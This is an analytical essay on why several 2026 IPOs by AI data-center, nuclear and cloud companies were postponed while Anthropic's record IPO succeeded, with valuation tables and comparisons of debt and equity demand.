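A few weeks earlier, on 21 September, SoftBank had offered $10 billion and €1 billion of bonds to pay for its investment in OpenAI, Reuters reported in *Softbank Group launches over $10 billion in bonds for OpenAI investment*. The press reported SB Energy's delay the same day. Early interest in the bonds was more than $20 billion, according to the Bloomberg report that Goswami linked to as evidence of healthy demand. SoftBank raised $11.1 billion, the largest corporate junk bond sale on record, according to Gulf Times' *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026).

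Early demand for SoftBank's bonds was about twice the amount on offer. That is less than the demand reported for Oura's failed IPO, which was about five times the offer according to Primack's source and about four times according to a Reuters report cited by Huxiu. SoftBank succeeded because it accepted the market's price. It had to promise the highest yields in its history, according to AsiaOne's *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026). There is no sign that SB Energy had made a similar concession to share buyers, so the contrast Semafor drew between the two deals was partly a difference in how much the sellers were willing to concede.

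A concession is also cheaper for a borrower than for a company listing its shares. One more percentage point on $11.1 billion costs SoftBank $111 million a year until the bonds mature. If SB Energy had cut its valuation from $50 billion to $40 billion, its existing owners' shares would have been worth $10 billion less on the first day.

Lenders and shareholders also carry different risks. Lenders get paid first, but never more than they are owed, and shareholders get whatever is left. In the table, a hypothetical company must repay $10 billion next year, including interest, and three outcomes for its assets are equally likely. The last two columns show the view of a more cautious investor, who expects the assets to be worth a fifth less in every case.

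| Value of the assets | Lenders get | Shareholders get | Lenders, cautious view | Shareholders, cautious view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion |
| $15 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| $8 billion | $8 billion | Nothing | $6.4 billion | Nothing |
| Average | $9.3 billion | $8.3 billion | $8.8 billion | $5.3 billion |

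The cautious investor values the debt only 6% lower but the shares 36% lower. A fund with serious doubts about AI data centers can still lend to a company that builds them, at a slightly higher interest rate, but the same doubts would lead it to reject the company's IPO price. Lenders also receive interest from the start and usually get their money back within a few years. SB Energy's shareholders would have to wait until at least 2028 for the first rent from Ohio.

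Who was borrowing mattered at least as much. SoftBank's bonds are senior and unsecured, so their holders have no claim on a particular asset but rank ahead of shareholders and any junior debt. SoftBank can repay them out of everything it owns, including its stakes in the chip designer Arm and a large Japanese phone company. A buyer of SB Energy's shares would have depended mainly on one unbuilt site. The lenders to Project Jupiter also had the first claim, but their loan still lost about a tenth of its value because the project has little besides an unfinished campus to repay them with.

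SoftBank's lenders were still exposed to OpenAI's risk, because SoftBank was investing their money in it. They could end up financing SB Energy too. If public investors don't provide the $17 billion or more that SB Energy's projects need from shareholders, SoftBank could borrow the money and buy the shares itself. But it would have to raise one and a half times as much as in its record debt sale, from lenders who had already demanded its highest yields ever.

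## How far the postponements spread, inside and outside AI

SB Energy could turn to its parent, SoftBank, for money, but most of the other companies waiting to list had no such parent and had to approach investors who already knew which sales had failed.

Investors value a new company largely by the share prices of similar listed companies, or peers. If its peers trade at ten times their yearly revenue, a company with yearly revenue of $100 million is worth about $1 billion. If the peers' shares fall 30% during its roadshow, its value drops to about $700 million, even though its own business hasn't changed.

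Investors also learn from each other's refusals. Ivo Welch showed in a 1992 model of IPOs that learning this way can lead funds to ignore their own research. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth its price or not, and each fund's research gives the right answer two times out of three. A fund with a favorable result would normally buy. But if it knows that two other funds got unfavorable results and refused, the chance that the share is worth its price drops from two-thirds to one-third, so it refuses too. A fourth fund should learn nothing from this third refusal, because the third fund would have refused whatever its research showed. Funds rarely see each other's orders, but everyone learns from a postponement that many funds refused.

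Sellers follow the same news, and an owner who expects prices to recover has a reason to wait. Lawrence Benveniste and three colleagues found in 2003 that American companies decide whether to complete an IPO, and on what terms, partly by watching other IPOs under way.

### Holtec

Holtec had an established business when it tried to list. It makes components for nuclear plants, including waste containers, and has served more than 150 reactors. It reported net income of $205.6 million on revenue of $269.9 million for the first half of 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Manufacturers rarely keep three-quarters of their revenue as profit, so the net income probably includes one-off gains. The target valuation of about $10 billion was more than 18 times annual revenue at the first-half rate.

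Much of that price was for newer, riskier projects. Holtec wanted the money to help restart Palisades, a closed nuclear plant in Michigan, and to develop a small reactor of its own design. Investors compared Holtec with companies that hope to sell reactors to data centers because of these projects.

Holtec began its roadshow on 8 September, offering 50 million shares at $15 to $18. By 16 September, shares in three reactor developers had fallen by an average of 22.5%, with NuScale down 25.8%, X-energy 23.9% and Oklo 17.8%, according to *Holtec Scraps $900M IPO* (Prior, 2026). If Holtec's range was fair on 8 September, the same average fall would have reduced it to about $11.60 to $14 eight days later. At the middle of the range, the sale would then have raised about $640 million instead of $825 million. Holtec had more existing business than these companies, so a smaller reduction might have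 been fair, but its range was probably out of date before the roadshow ended.

Buyers of earlier nuclear IPOs had also lost money. Standard Nuclear was trading more than 20% below its July IPO price, and X-energy was nearly 37% below its April debut level.

Holtec's chief executive, Kris Singh, told the Financial Times on 16 September that the market's turn against data centers had caused the postponement. "Our business, rightly or wrongly, is viewed as connected to it," Singh said, in an extract published in nuclear-news' *Huge nuclear energy initial public offering put on hold amid economic concerns* (2026). The next day, according to Moltzen, the company said more broadly that investors had lost confidence in new public offerings, including nuclear ones. The fall in reactor shares supports Holtec's account, though companies tend to blame the market for a failed IPO, as Oura did.

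Holtec also had its own problems. Some institutions disliked a share structure that would have left Singh with majority voting control. On 31 August, a week before the roadshow, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that its inspectors had found radioactive contamination in one work area at Palisades at 13 times the level at which work should have stopped. The regulator put its findings in the least serious safety category, but they could have made a careful buyer doubt the restart schedule, which had already slipped.

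On 21 September, four days after the postponement, Holtec disclosed that a fuel assembly had tilted while workers were loading the Palisades reactor, and that loading had stopped. Investors on the roadshow had no public information about this, so it can't explain why they held back, but it could have made a second attempt harder. Holtec had planned to keep its filing and perhaps return within three to six months, but Huxiu reported that it withdrew the filing on 25 September. If Huxiu is right, the loading problem may have changed the timetable.

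NuScale and Oklo shares each regained about 10% after an unrelated announcement that week. The reactor maker Westinghouse had recently filed for an American IPO, which, like Holtec's, would test demand for nuclear shares.

### AirTrunk

AirTrunk's property trust should have been easier to sell than a company with unbuilt sites, because its data centers were running and large cloud companies were paying rent on them. Blackstone and the Canadian pension investor CPP Investments had bought AirTrunk for A$24 billion in 2024. They planned to raise about $1.5 billion from the trust's IPO at a valuation of about $15 billion, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone-backed AirTrunk delays Singapore Reit IPO amid AI stock sell-off, sources say* (2026).

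People buy such trusts mainly for the yearly payout. AirTrunk first planned to offer a yield of 5.5% and then considered about 6%, but investors remained cautious, according to 观点网's *AirTrunk推迟新加坡15亿美元REIT IPO至明年* (2026), a Chinese report on the delay. On 13 October the ten-year US Treasury yield was 5.22%. At 6%, a buyer would have received less than 0.8 percentage points extra for taking on the risks of a single industry, a few large tenants and foreign currencies.

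If the $15 billion valuation assumed a yield of 5.5%, the trust would have paid out $825 million a year. The table shows what that income would be worth at other yields.

| Yield offered | Extra yield over Treasuries | Value of the trust |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0.28 points | $15.0 billion |
| 6.0% | 0.78 points | $13.8 billion |
| 7.22% | 2 points | $11.4 billion |

The owners would have had to accept a valuation about a quarter lower to offer a yield two percentage points above Treasuries. This comparison slightly undervalues AirTrunk, because its rents can rise over time, unlike the payments on an ordinary Treasury bond.

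*黑石AirTrunk推迟15亿美元REIT IPO*, by 杨, distinguishes Firmus, which had a valuation problem, from AirTrunk, whose listing failed because of interest rates. It also concedes that a higher yield is simply a lower valuation. But the buyers' reasons differed. Firmus's buyers doubted that profits would arrive, while AirTrunk's wanted a better return on rents that tenants were already paying.

The Business Times, which carried a Reuters story, instead linked the delay to the selloff in technology and AI shares. The timing fits higher interest rates better. AirTrunk had planned to start its roadshow in early October, when Treasury yields were near their peak, and Firmus did not withdraw until 9 October. Vitro, the data center business of the Philippine telecom company PLDT, also postponed its property trust's IPO to 2027 that month, citing higher rates.

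AirTrunk had also sought a loan of about 2 billion Singapore dollars alongside the IPO, to buy data centers for the trust and refinance debt. Bloomberg had called the loan an important test because local banks were close to their limits on lending to the industry. Without the IPO, Blackstone and CPP keep the data centers and their rents, so they can wait. One person familiar with the plans said AirTrunk was aiming to list by early 2027, and 杨 expects the listing in the first or second quarter.

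### Elice, which did not postpone

Elice started trading in South Korea on 20 October, and its shares fell 32% that day. That was the worst debut on record for a South Korean company raising more than $100 million, according to Reuters' *S. Korean firm's debut plunge adds to investor concerns about AI spending* (2026). The analysis that KSL carried on 22 October wrongly listed Elice among the companies that had shelved their IPOs. Elice buys Nvidia chips, rents out their computing power and builds small modular data centers, but it does not design chips. It began in 2015 as a platform for teaching people to code.

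Elice sold its shares just before its peers' prices dropped. On 6 October it set its IPO price at 90,500 won, the top of its range, and raised 201.1 billion won (about $150 million). Over the next two weeks, Firmus withdrew, AirTrunk's delay became public and CoreWeave's shares plunged. Nicholas Tan of Aequitas Research told Lee (2026), in *Little-known Korean AI firm grabs spotlight as Wall Street's AI litmus test*, that listed AI cloud companies had lost 20% to 60% of their value in about a month. Elice's 32% fall is well within that range.

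Institutions had ordered about 389 times as many shares as were available. The orders totaled tens of trillions of won, for a company worth about 1 trillion. On the first day of trading, institutions sold 35.4 billion won more in shares than they bought. As at Oura, heavy oversubscription was poor evidence of lasting demand.

Elice had few of the faults that investors found in Firmus. It made an operating profit of 10.3 billion won on revenue of about 34 billion in the first half of 2026. But its IPO price valued it at about 15 times its yearly sales, according to MarketWatch's *South Korean IPO flop is the latest in a string of disappointments* (2026), and South Korea's Kospi index had already fallen about 40% from its June peak.

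CoreWeave and Nebius shares each fell more than 5% on the day Elice debuted, probably because the selloff that had been going on for weeks hurt all three companies. Some commentators blamed Elice, but investors could probably learn little about either company from the share price of one worth about $500 million. Reuters also reported that Elice weighed on the Kospi, which fell 3.7%. Elice trades on a separate market, Kosdaq, so it could only have affected the index through investors' mood.

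Elice's shares rose almost 30% the next day, after strong results from SpaceX, and 17% the day after that. By 22 October they were 3.4% above the IPO price. Little can have changed in the business in three days, so the owners of a company that had postponed because of a similar fall would have had good reason to wait for calmer trading before accepting a much lower price.

### DayOne

DayOne had a large operating business and kept its plan to list after the September failures. In late September it still planned to list as early as November, according to Reuters' *Data centre IPO hopefuls brave tougher market as investor scrutiny grows* (2026). It filed publicly on 5 October, after Holtec, SB Energy and Oura had all postponed. By 21 October, the day after Elice's debut, it was considering delaying the sale or cutting it from up to $5 billion to between $2.5 billion and $3 billion. It paused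 the plan in November, as investors began to doubt that the industry's valuations could last, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *新加坡數據中心運營商DayOne傳暫緩美國IPO計劃*.

DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $512 million, more than in all of 2025, according to *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026), a Chinese article on the company's prospectus. DayOne was charging customers for 666 megawatts of capacity, up from 213 a year earlier, and most of its contracts last 10 to 15 years. It had once sought a valuation of about $20 billion, some 20 times its yearly revenue, whereas Firmus had sought about 600 times its revenue.

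The fall in data center shares between September and November explains DayOne's change of plan better than the company's main weakness, its dependence on one customer, because investors could have objected to that in either month. The customer provided 69% of DayOne's revenue. The prospectus describes it as a technology company with a leading short-video platform, and The Information identified it as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

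In the first half of the year, the company spent $3.1 billion on land, equipment and construction, while its operations brought in $14 million of cash. At that pace, a $5 billion IPO would have paid for about ten months of this spending, and a $2.5 billion IPO for about five.

DayOne has so far covered the difference by borrowing $4.4 billion and privately selling preferred shares now worth $6.4 billion on its balance sheet. If it has not listed by the end of 2030, a qualifying majority of those shareholders can require it to arrange a way for them to sell. This deadline is much looser than Firmus's 30 November, so DayOne can slow its construction and wait to list.

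### Nscale and Switch

Nscale's IPO first slipped in October, partly because of SEC comments on its filing. The company filed an amended prospectus on 12 November but was already considering a delay until 2027 by then, according to a Telegraph report relayed in Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026). By December, the main obstacle appears to have been the price. Management had hoped for a valuation of more than $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion, according to Eastmoney.

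Investors were still offering about $16 billion to $19 billion, 10% to 30% more than the $14.6 billion valuation at which Nscale had raised money in March. The gap between these offers and what Nscale wanted could mean that Nscale had asked for too much or that its peers' shares had fallen since September. AI cloud shares fell 20% to 60%, and a fall of that size would reduce a $30 billion company to between $12 billion and $24 billion, a range that includes all the offers.

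Nscale also shares a weakness with Firmus and SB Energy. Of its $105.8 billion of active and signed contracts in November, only $6.4 billion, or 6%, came from active ones (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* treats the unbuilt data centers as a problem for the valuation.

In September, Nscale agreed to raise more than $3 billion in convertible financing, of which Nvidia committed $2 billion. A convertible is usually a loan that the lender can exchange for shares if the company does well, or ask to have repaid if it does badly. This suits investors who like a company but disagree with its owners about the price. Nscale's total debt rose from $137 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion three months later, which probably includes part of this financing.

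Nscale still needs to raise at least $30 billion for a campus in West Virginia that will serve Anthropic, its largest customer. The contract is worth up to $44.6 billion, or 42% of Nscale's total, and Anthropic can cancel it if Nscale fails to raise the money or get the site running on time. The IPO was expected to bring in about $3 billion and make borrowing easier. Each delay therefore puts a contract that makes up much of Nscale's value at greater risk, which gives investors another reason to offer less for its shares.

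Nscale had earlier said it could fund itself for at least 12 months. In November it told investors it would need more money in 2027, and it has slowed hiring until the IPO is complete. If it still needs to list in March, it may have to accept a price close to what investors suggested.

Much less is known about Switch, which was a listed company until investment firms bought it in 2022. Reuters's sources gave no specific reason for the delay of its IPO to later in 2026, but higher interest rates or a reluctance to compete with Anthropic could explain it. American rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before its roadshow, so Switch had almost no chance of listing that year unless it had published by early December.

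### Companies outside AI

Two companies with little connection to AI also postponed American IPOs around the end of September, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Ecorazzi's *Wall Street’s IPO Market Loses Momentum as Investors Become More Selective* (2026). EG Group runs gas stations and convenience stores, and Bamboo sells home insurance. Rising interest rates could have hurt EG, which has long carried heavy debts, but they are a less obvious problem for an insurance business.

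These cases are weak evidence that the whole market was difficult. The summary gives no reasons for either delay, and Clear Street and Agibank had run into trouble in February, before interest rates rose in the autumn.

Poor returns on earlier IPOs may help explain why buyers were cautious. By 17 December 2025, shares in American technology companies that had listed that year were on average 7.3% below their IPO price, according to Renaissance Capital figures that Huxiu quotes. Only about a quarter of the companies that had raised more than $100 million were trading above their IPO price.

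The mood then improved quickly. Renaissance's exchange-traded fund of recently listed companies gained 42% in the second quarter of 2026. Huxiu argues that this encouraged companies to expect higher prices in the autumn, just before markets became more volatile. The fund buys shares after they have started trading, so the figure does not measure what IPO buyers earned, and it does not cover returns after June. Individual companies' results varied widely, from Cerebras's first-day jump in May to X-energy's slide after its April debut.

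### Which explanation fits which company

The table shows how much each of three factors probably contributed to the postponements. "Weak market" includes higher interest rates and a general reluctance to buy new shares. "Company faults" includes asking for too high a price.

| Company | Doubts about AI infrastructure | Weak market | Company faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtec | Main cause | Some effect | Some effect |
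| SB Energy | Large effect | Some effect | Large effect |
| Oura | Little sign | Some effect | Main cause |
| Firmus | Large effect | Some effect | Main cause |
| AirTrunk | Some effect | Main cause | Little sign |
| DayOne | Main cause | Some effect | Some effect |
| Nscale | Large effect | Some effect | Large effect |
| Switch | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| EG Group, Bamboo | Little sign | Possible | Unknown |

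Company faults don't explain everything, because AirTrunk and DayOne had working data centers and paying tenants and still could not list on terms they would accept. Faults better explain how far apart buyers and sellers were. AirTrunk tried to attract buyers by offering half a percentage point more yield, while Nscale wanted well over one and a half times the highest valuation that investors suggested.

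A weak market for all new shares doesn't explain why companies linked to data centers did so much worse than others. In late September the S&P 500 was still close to its record, even though the reactor developers had lost about a fifth of their value earlier in the month. But the index is a poor guide to demand for IPOs. A better test would be to count how many companies outside AI listed successfully in the same weeks. Without that count, two postponements can't show whether the failure rate was unusually high.

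Doubts about AI infrastructure therefore explain more of the cases than anything else, but investors did not necessarily doubt that people would use AI. Revenue at DayOne and Elice was growing fast. Goldman Sachs analysts quoted by 杨 expected a shortage of 0.7 gigawatts of data center capacity in Australia and New Zealand by 2030 and thought that financing was the real constraint. On 13 October Hock Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom, warned that money could replace scarce components as the industry's main bottleneck. An investor could agree with all of this and still refuse to pay in advance for data centers that might be late, expensive or unprofitable.

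Kim Hak-joon, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities in Seoul, was less sure about demand and told Reuters that even the current level was hard to estimate. If that uncertainty had been the main problem, AirTrunk's existing rents should have made its trust attractive by comparison. The trust evidently wasn't attractive enough at a yield of 6%, though with only a few large tenants it is still partly exposed to a fall in demand.

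The number of postponements also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Many of the same large funds consider each IPO, value the companies against the same few listed peers, and know which earlier sales failed. A single fall in AI cloud shares could have led DayOne, Nscale and Switch all to wait, in which case their three delays add little evidence beyond the fall itself.

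## Whether the largest AI companies could still raise money

Goswami wrote in September that first-order AI trades were holding up. This could mean that the largest AI companies could still find buyers for new shares and bonds, or that shares investors already owned were keeping their value. Both were true in September. By late November the largest companies could still raise money, but most listed AI shares had fallen a long way.

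### The evidence in September

The best test available in September was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had merged with his AI lab xAI in February. It sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), raising $75 billion in the largest IPO on record at the time. SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026) reported that the shares closed at about $161 on their first day, 12 June. On 23 September, the day after Semafor published its report, they closed at $148.36, still 10% above the IPO price, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Fall 0.59% Over Monthlong Period Through Oct. 23* (2026).

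The large American stock indexes were also near record highs, and SoftBank was finding plenty of buyers for its bonds. But shares in companies that hoped to sell reactors to data centers had lost about a fifth of their value. Semafor's contrast was therefore accurate on the day it was published.

The evidence on whether the largest AI companies could still raise money came mostly from the prices of shares that companies had sold months earlier. No AI lab tried to list in September, so nobody knew whether investors would buy a very large amount of new stock. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs whose listings could have shown this, had both delayed them past the expected dates.

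### OpenAI's delay to 2027

OpenAI had little trouble raising money privately. In March it reported a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 11 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that concerns about AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". When the interviewer pressed him for a year, he said, "I would say not 2026."

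Altman was referring to the alarm that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned publicly that AI companies were moving quickly and irresponsibly. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was "easier to talk about apocalyptic fears of the future than concerns of the present". Investors had present concerns about OpenAI, and these also weighed on SB Energy.

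The timing is another reason for doubt. In June, about three months before Coxon resigned, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was looking to 2027 for its listing. The resignation therefore can't have prompted the idea of waiting, though it may have settled the decision. More general safety worries could have prompted it, but only OpenAI's directors know how much those worries mattered.

A weak market doesn't explain the delay any better. In June, recently listed American shares were finishing an excellent quarter, and Holtec had not yet postponed its listing when Altman spoke to Fortune. More likely, OpenAI was not ready, or did not want to sell shares at the same time as Anthropic. According to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026), analysts had argued that listing first could be decisive because there might not be enough investor demand for two such large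 AI offerings at once. OpenAI's delay is therefore poor evidence that the largest companies couldn't sell shares, and its March funding round is too old to prove that they could in the autumn.

### Anthropic's path to a price

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, filed confidentially for its IPO on 1 June. The expected date moved from September to October and then to November, without an announcement from the company.

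Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. The rules then largely determined the timetable, as FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?* explains. The roadshow had to wait 15 days after publication, so it could start on 10 November at the earliest. The accounts in the prospectus ran only to June and would be too old after 12 November, so Anthropic had to add third-quarter figures. A roadshow of about a week then put the pricing on 18 or 19 November.

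This timetable coincided with a fall in the stock market for Anthropic. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

Investors' expectations for Anthropic's value also fell, from about $2 trillion over the summer to about $1.5 trillion in October. After the selloff, potential buyers were discussing $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (2026). Some told Reuters that $1.5 trillion was too high, and investors questioned whether the roadshow could go ahead that week.

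Anthropic then emailed its bankers a draft filing that showed 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each, worth up to $69.3 billion. In a second email, it told them the pricing details were inaccurate. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) published the actual terms, which were 825 million shares at $70 to $78. At the top of the range, the offer was worth $64.4 billion, 7% less than the draft. The company has not publicly explained the change. It may have corrected a mistake or decided at the last minute to ask for less.

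Either way, the published range was a concession. The Financial Times later valued Anthropic at $1.49 trillion at $83 a share, which implies about 18 billion shares, including employees' options and other promised shares. At that share count, the range of $70 to $78 a share valued the company at roughly $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion, about a third less than hoped for in the summer. Buyers had already been discussing the value at the bottom of the range.

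By Sunday 15 November, investors had ordered close to seven times the shares Anthropic was offering, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). Oura and Elice had also attracted orders for several times their offers, so such figures prove little by themselves. The sale is better evidence, because Anthropic then set the price at $83, above the range, and sold more shares than it had planned.

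Anthropic's last private funding round, in May, had valued it at $965 billion including the new money. Without the roughly $105 billion that the company was about to receive at pricing, the $1.49 trillion valuation is about $1.38 trillion, so new investors paid around 40% more than private investors had six months earlier. Firmus, by contrast, had wanted more than twice its August price after only two months.

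### How $61 billion became $119.5 billion

At the middle of the original price range, Anthropic's offer would have raised $61 billion. At $83 a share, the same 825 million shares would have raised $68.5 billion, which is why some early reports said the IPO would raise at least $68 billion. The final sum was much larger because the company and its underwriters added shares twice, and seven other companies bought shares in a separate sale.

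| Step | Shares added | Total shares | Total raised at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer announced on 10 November | 825 million | 825 million | $68.5 billion |
| Increase at pricing on 18 November | 155 million | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Underwriters' option | 147 million | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion |
| Private sale to seven companies | 313 million | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

Anthropic (2026) announced the larger offer on the evening of the pricing. All 155 million extra shares were newly issued, so the company received the money from them. The offer raised $81.3 billion at pricing, $20 billion more than it would have raised at the middle of the price range. About $7 billion of the difference came from the higher price and $13 billion from the additional shares.

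The underwriters' option usually covers 15% of an offer, so it grew too, from 124 million shares to 147 million. By 20 November the underwriters had used all of it, according to Anthropic (2026). News reports give both $81.3 billion, which excludes the option, and $93.5 billion, which includes it, and both figures are correct. Both exceed the $75 billion that SpaceX raised before its underwriters used their own option, which brought its total to $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

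Nearly all the money from Anthropic's IPO went to the company's expansion rather than to insiders. Its seven co-founders sold 23.6 million shares for just under $2 billion, or 2% of the IPO. At Oura, by contrast, existing owners would have sold 73% of the shares.

The private sale is weaker evidence of investor demand. The buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which design or make chips or rent out computing power. They paid the same $83 as everyone else, but AI labs are among the most important users of what they sell, so some of their $26 billion will probably return to them as orders. Critics had made the same objection to Nvidia's investment in Firmus. At Anthropic, however, these partners supplied 22% of the total, and the sale to other investors alone was still the largest IPO ever.

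### Whether prices held

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They fell to about $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price. That gain was ordinary by the standard of Hanley's figures from the 1980s, which showed an average initial gain of about 21% for shares priced above their range. IPO buyers had a paper gain of about $16 billion at the close.

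American indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their IPO price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next day Nvidia and AMD each fell by more than 13%, and Anthropic fell by 8.5%, to about $89 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). The Nasdaq lost its remaining gains for 2026, according to an NBC News report relayed by Slashdot (2026, *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains*).

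SoftBank's shares fell 14.5% in Tokyo, though its bonds had sold well in September. Investors gave several reasons for the selloff, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). They had worried for weeks about whether Nvidia would keep supporting the industry after Jensen Huang's resignation, and the election result could make new data centers harder to approve.

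In the following week Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85, 11% below the IPO price. They recovered quickly and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a summary that draws on CNBC.

SpaceX did worse, ending October at $134.72, 28 cents below its IPO price, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (2026). On 20 November it fell below $135 again, after reports that lenders had objected to Musk's plan to launch into orbit the chips that secured their loans. Bond buyers wanted a large premium, according to Moadel's *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price* (2026). A week later the shares were at $127.44, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). That was about a fifth below the first day's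 close.

The PHLX index of chip companies lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). On 4 December it fell another 6.4%, and Nvidia fell more than 7%, according to 商业侦探社's *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* ("AI shares all fell, so why could Anthropic still rise?") (2026), an article labelled as written by AI.

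Anthropic gained 4.1% that day and closed at a record, according to the same article. 钛媒体 reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, a Chinese news item, that the shares had dropped sharply that morning after rising for seven trading days in a row. Together, the two reports imply a close of about $126.

| Date (2026) | Anthropic (IPO price $83) | SpaceX (IPO price $135) | Other AI and technology shares |
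|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Not listed | $148.36 (+10%) | Large indexes near their records |
| 30 October | Not listed | $134.72 (just below) | – |
| 5 November | Not listed | – | Nasdaq Composite falls 5.5% |
| 19 November | $97.17 (+17%) | – | US indexes at seven-month lows |
| 20 November | About $89 (+7%) | Below $135 | Nvidia and AMD each fall more than 13% |
| 27 November | About $92 (+11%) | $127.44 (−6%) | – |
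| 30 November | $106.45 (+28%) | – | Chip index down about a quarter in two months |
| 4 December | About $126 (+52%) | – | Chip index falls 6.4% |

The claim that prices were holding up proved wrong within weeks of Semafor's report, for the largest companies as well as the small ones, including Nvidia and SoftBank, which are among the companies most central to the AI business. Anthropic is the exception, but only since the end of November. At $126 a share, it would be worth about $2.3 trillion, more than investors had hoped for in the summer.

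That price may not last, because so few of the shares can be traded. The IPO covered only about 8% of Anthropic's existing shares, judging by the market value Reuters calculated in November. Most other holders are probably under lock-ups, agreements not to sell for a set period. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, names insider sales and the end of the lock-ups as the main tests to come.

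Some small investors who bought in the IPO also had a reason not to sell right away. Fidelity bars customers from future IPOs if they sell within 15 days, and Robinhood may do so if they sell within 30, according to a CNBC report that Almazora cites. Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), so these rules may have kept a noticeable number of shares off the market.

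### Why Anthropic could sell when others couldn't

Revenue is the obvious difference between Anthropic and the companies that waited. Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Stan. That is about seven times the previous year's pace. Buyers of Anthropic's shares could look at money that customers had already paid, while buyers of SB Energy or Firmus had to trust construction schedules, because those companies expected most of their revenue after 2027.

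But revenue alone can't explain the difference, since DayOne also had plenty of it and was growing quickly. Anthropic was also more expensive. Reuters calculated on 20 November that Anthropic's shares traded at about 40 times the previous year's sales, while DayOne had sought about 20 times. Anthropic had lost $104 billion in nine months, much of it through a one-off charge, and it warned buyers in its prospectus that it would balance profits against "the public good". Investors were evidently paying for growth they expected to continue for years without a matching rise in the need for data centers. It is uncertain whether they are right, because Anthropic needs data centers too, even if other companies build many of them.

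Scarcity probably mattered as much. Many large investors saw Anthropic as one of the few ways to own part of a technology they could not ignore, according to the Reuters analysis that KSL carried. OpenAI's delay narrowed the choice of AI labs to Anthropic and SpaceX, which is also a rocket company. Investors had more choice in data centers and rented chips, where they could already buy shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and several others at prices well below September's. Firmus and Nscale had to be better or cheaper than those companies, but they were asking investors to pay more.

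Scarcity can attract investors whatever a company's size. A small company that offered something investors could not get elsewhere might also have sold its shares, and a second lab as large as Anthropic would find it harder to list than the first did. Altman told Semafor in November that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. OpenAI plans to sell shares in 2027, so he has an interest in that being true.

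Size does give a company an advantage with index funds, which copy a list of shares and have to buy every company on it, whatever the price. The Nasdaq-100 is made up of the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, and Anthropic joins it on 21 December. Buyers in the IPO could expect these funds to need shares within weeks or months. Oura, at about $13 billion, would have been too small for the index.

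Index funds' purchases probably have only a small effect on the price, because other investors know about them in advance and buy early to sell to the funds. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that joining the S&P 500 raised a share's price by an average of 7.4% in the 1990s, but by less than 1% in the decade to 2020. Index funds may have made Anthropic's IPO a little easier to sell, but they can't account for much of the 52% rise.

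The remaining difference is how each company set its price. Anthropic went to investors with a range well below earlier hopes, found strong demand, and then raised the range. Firmus began with a fixed price far above its last one and had to back down publicly. As far as has been reported, SB Energy never showed investors a lower figure. It is impossible to know how many of the postponed IPOs would have succeeded at a price a third below the owners' hopes. Nscale's probably would have at least partly succeeded, since investors named a price at which they were interested.

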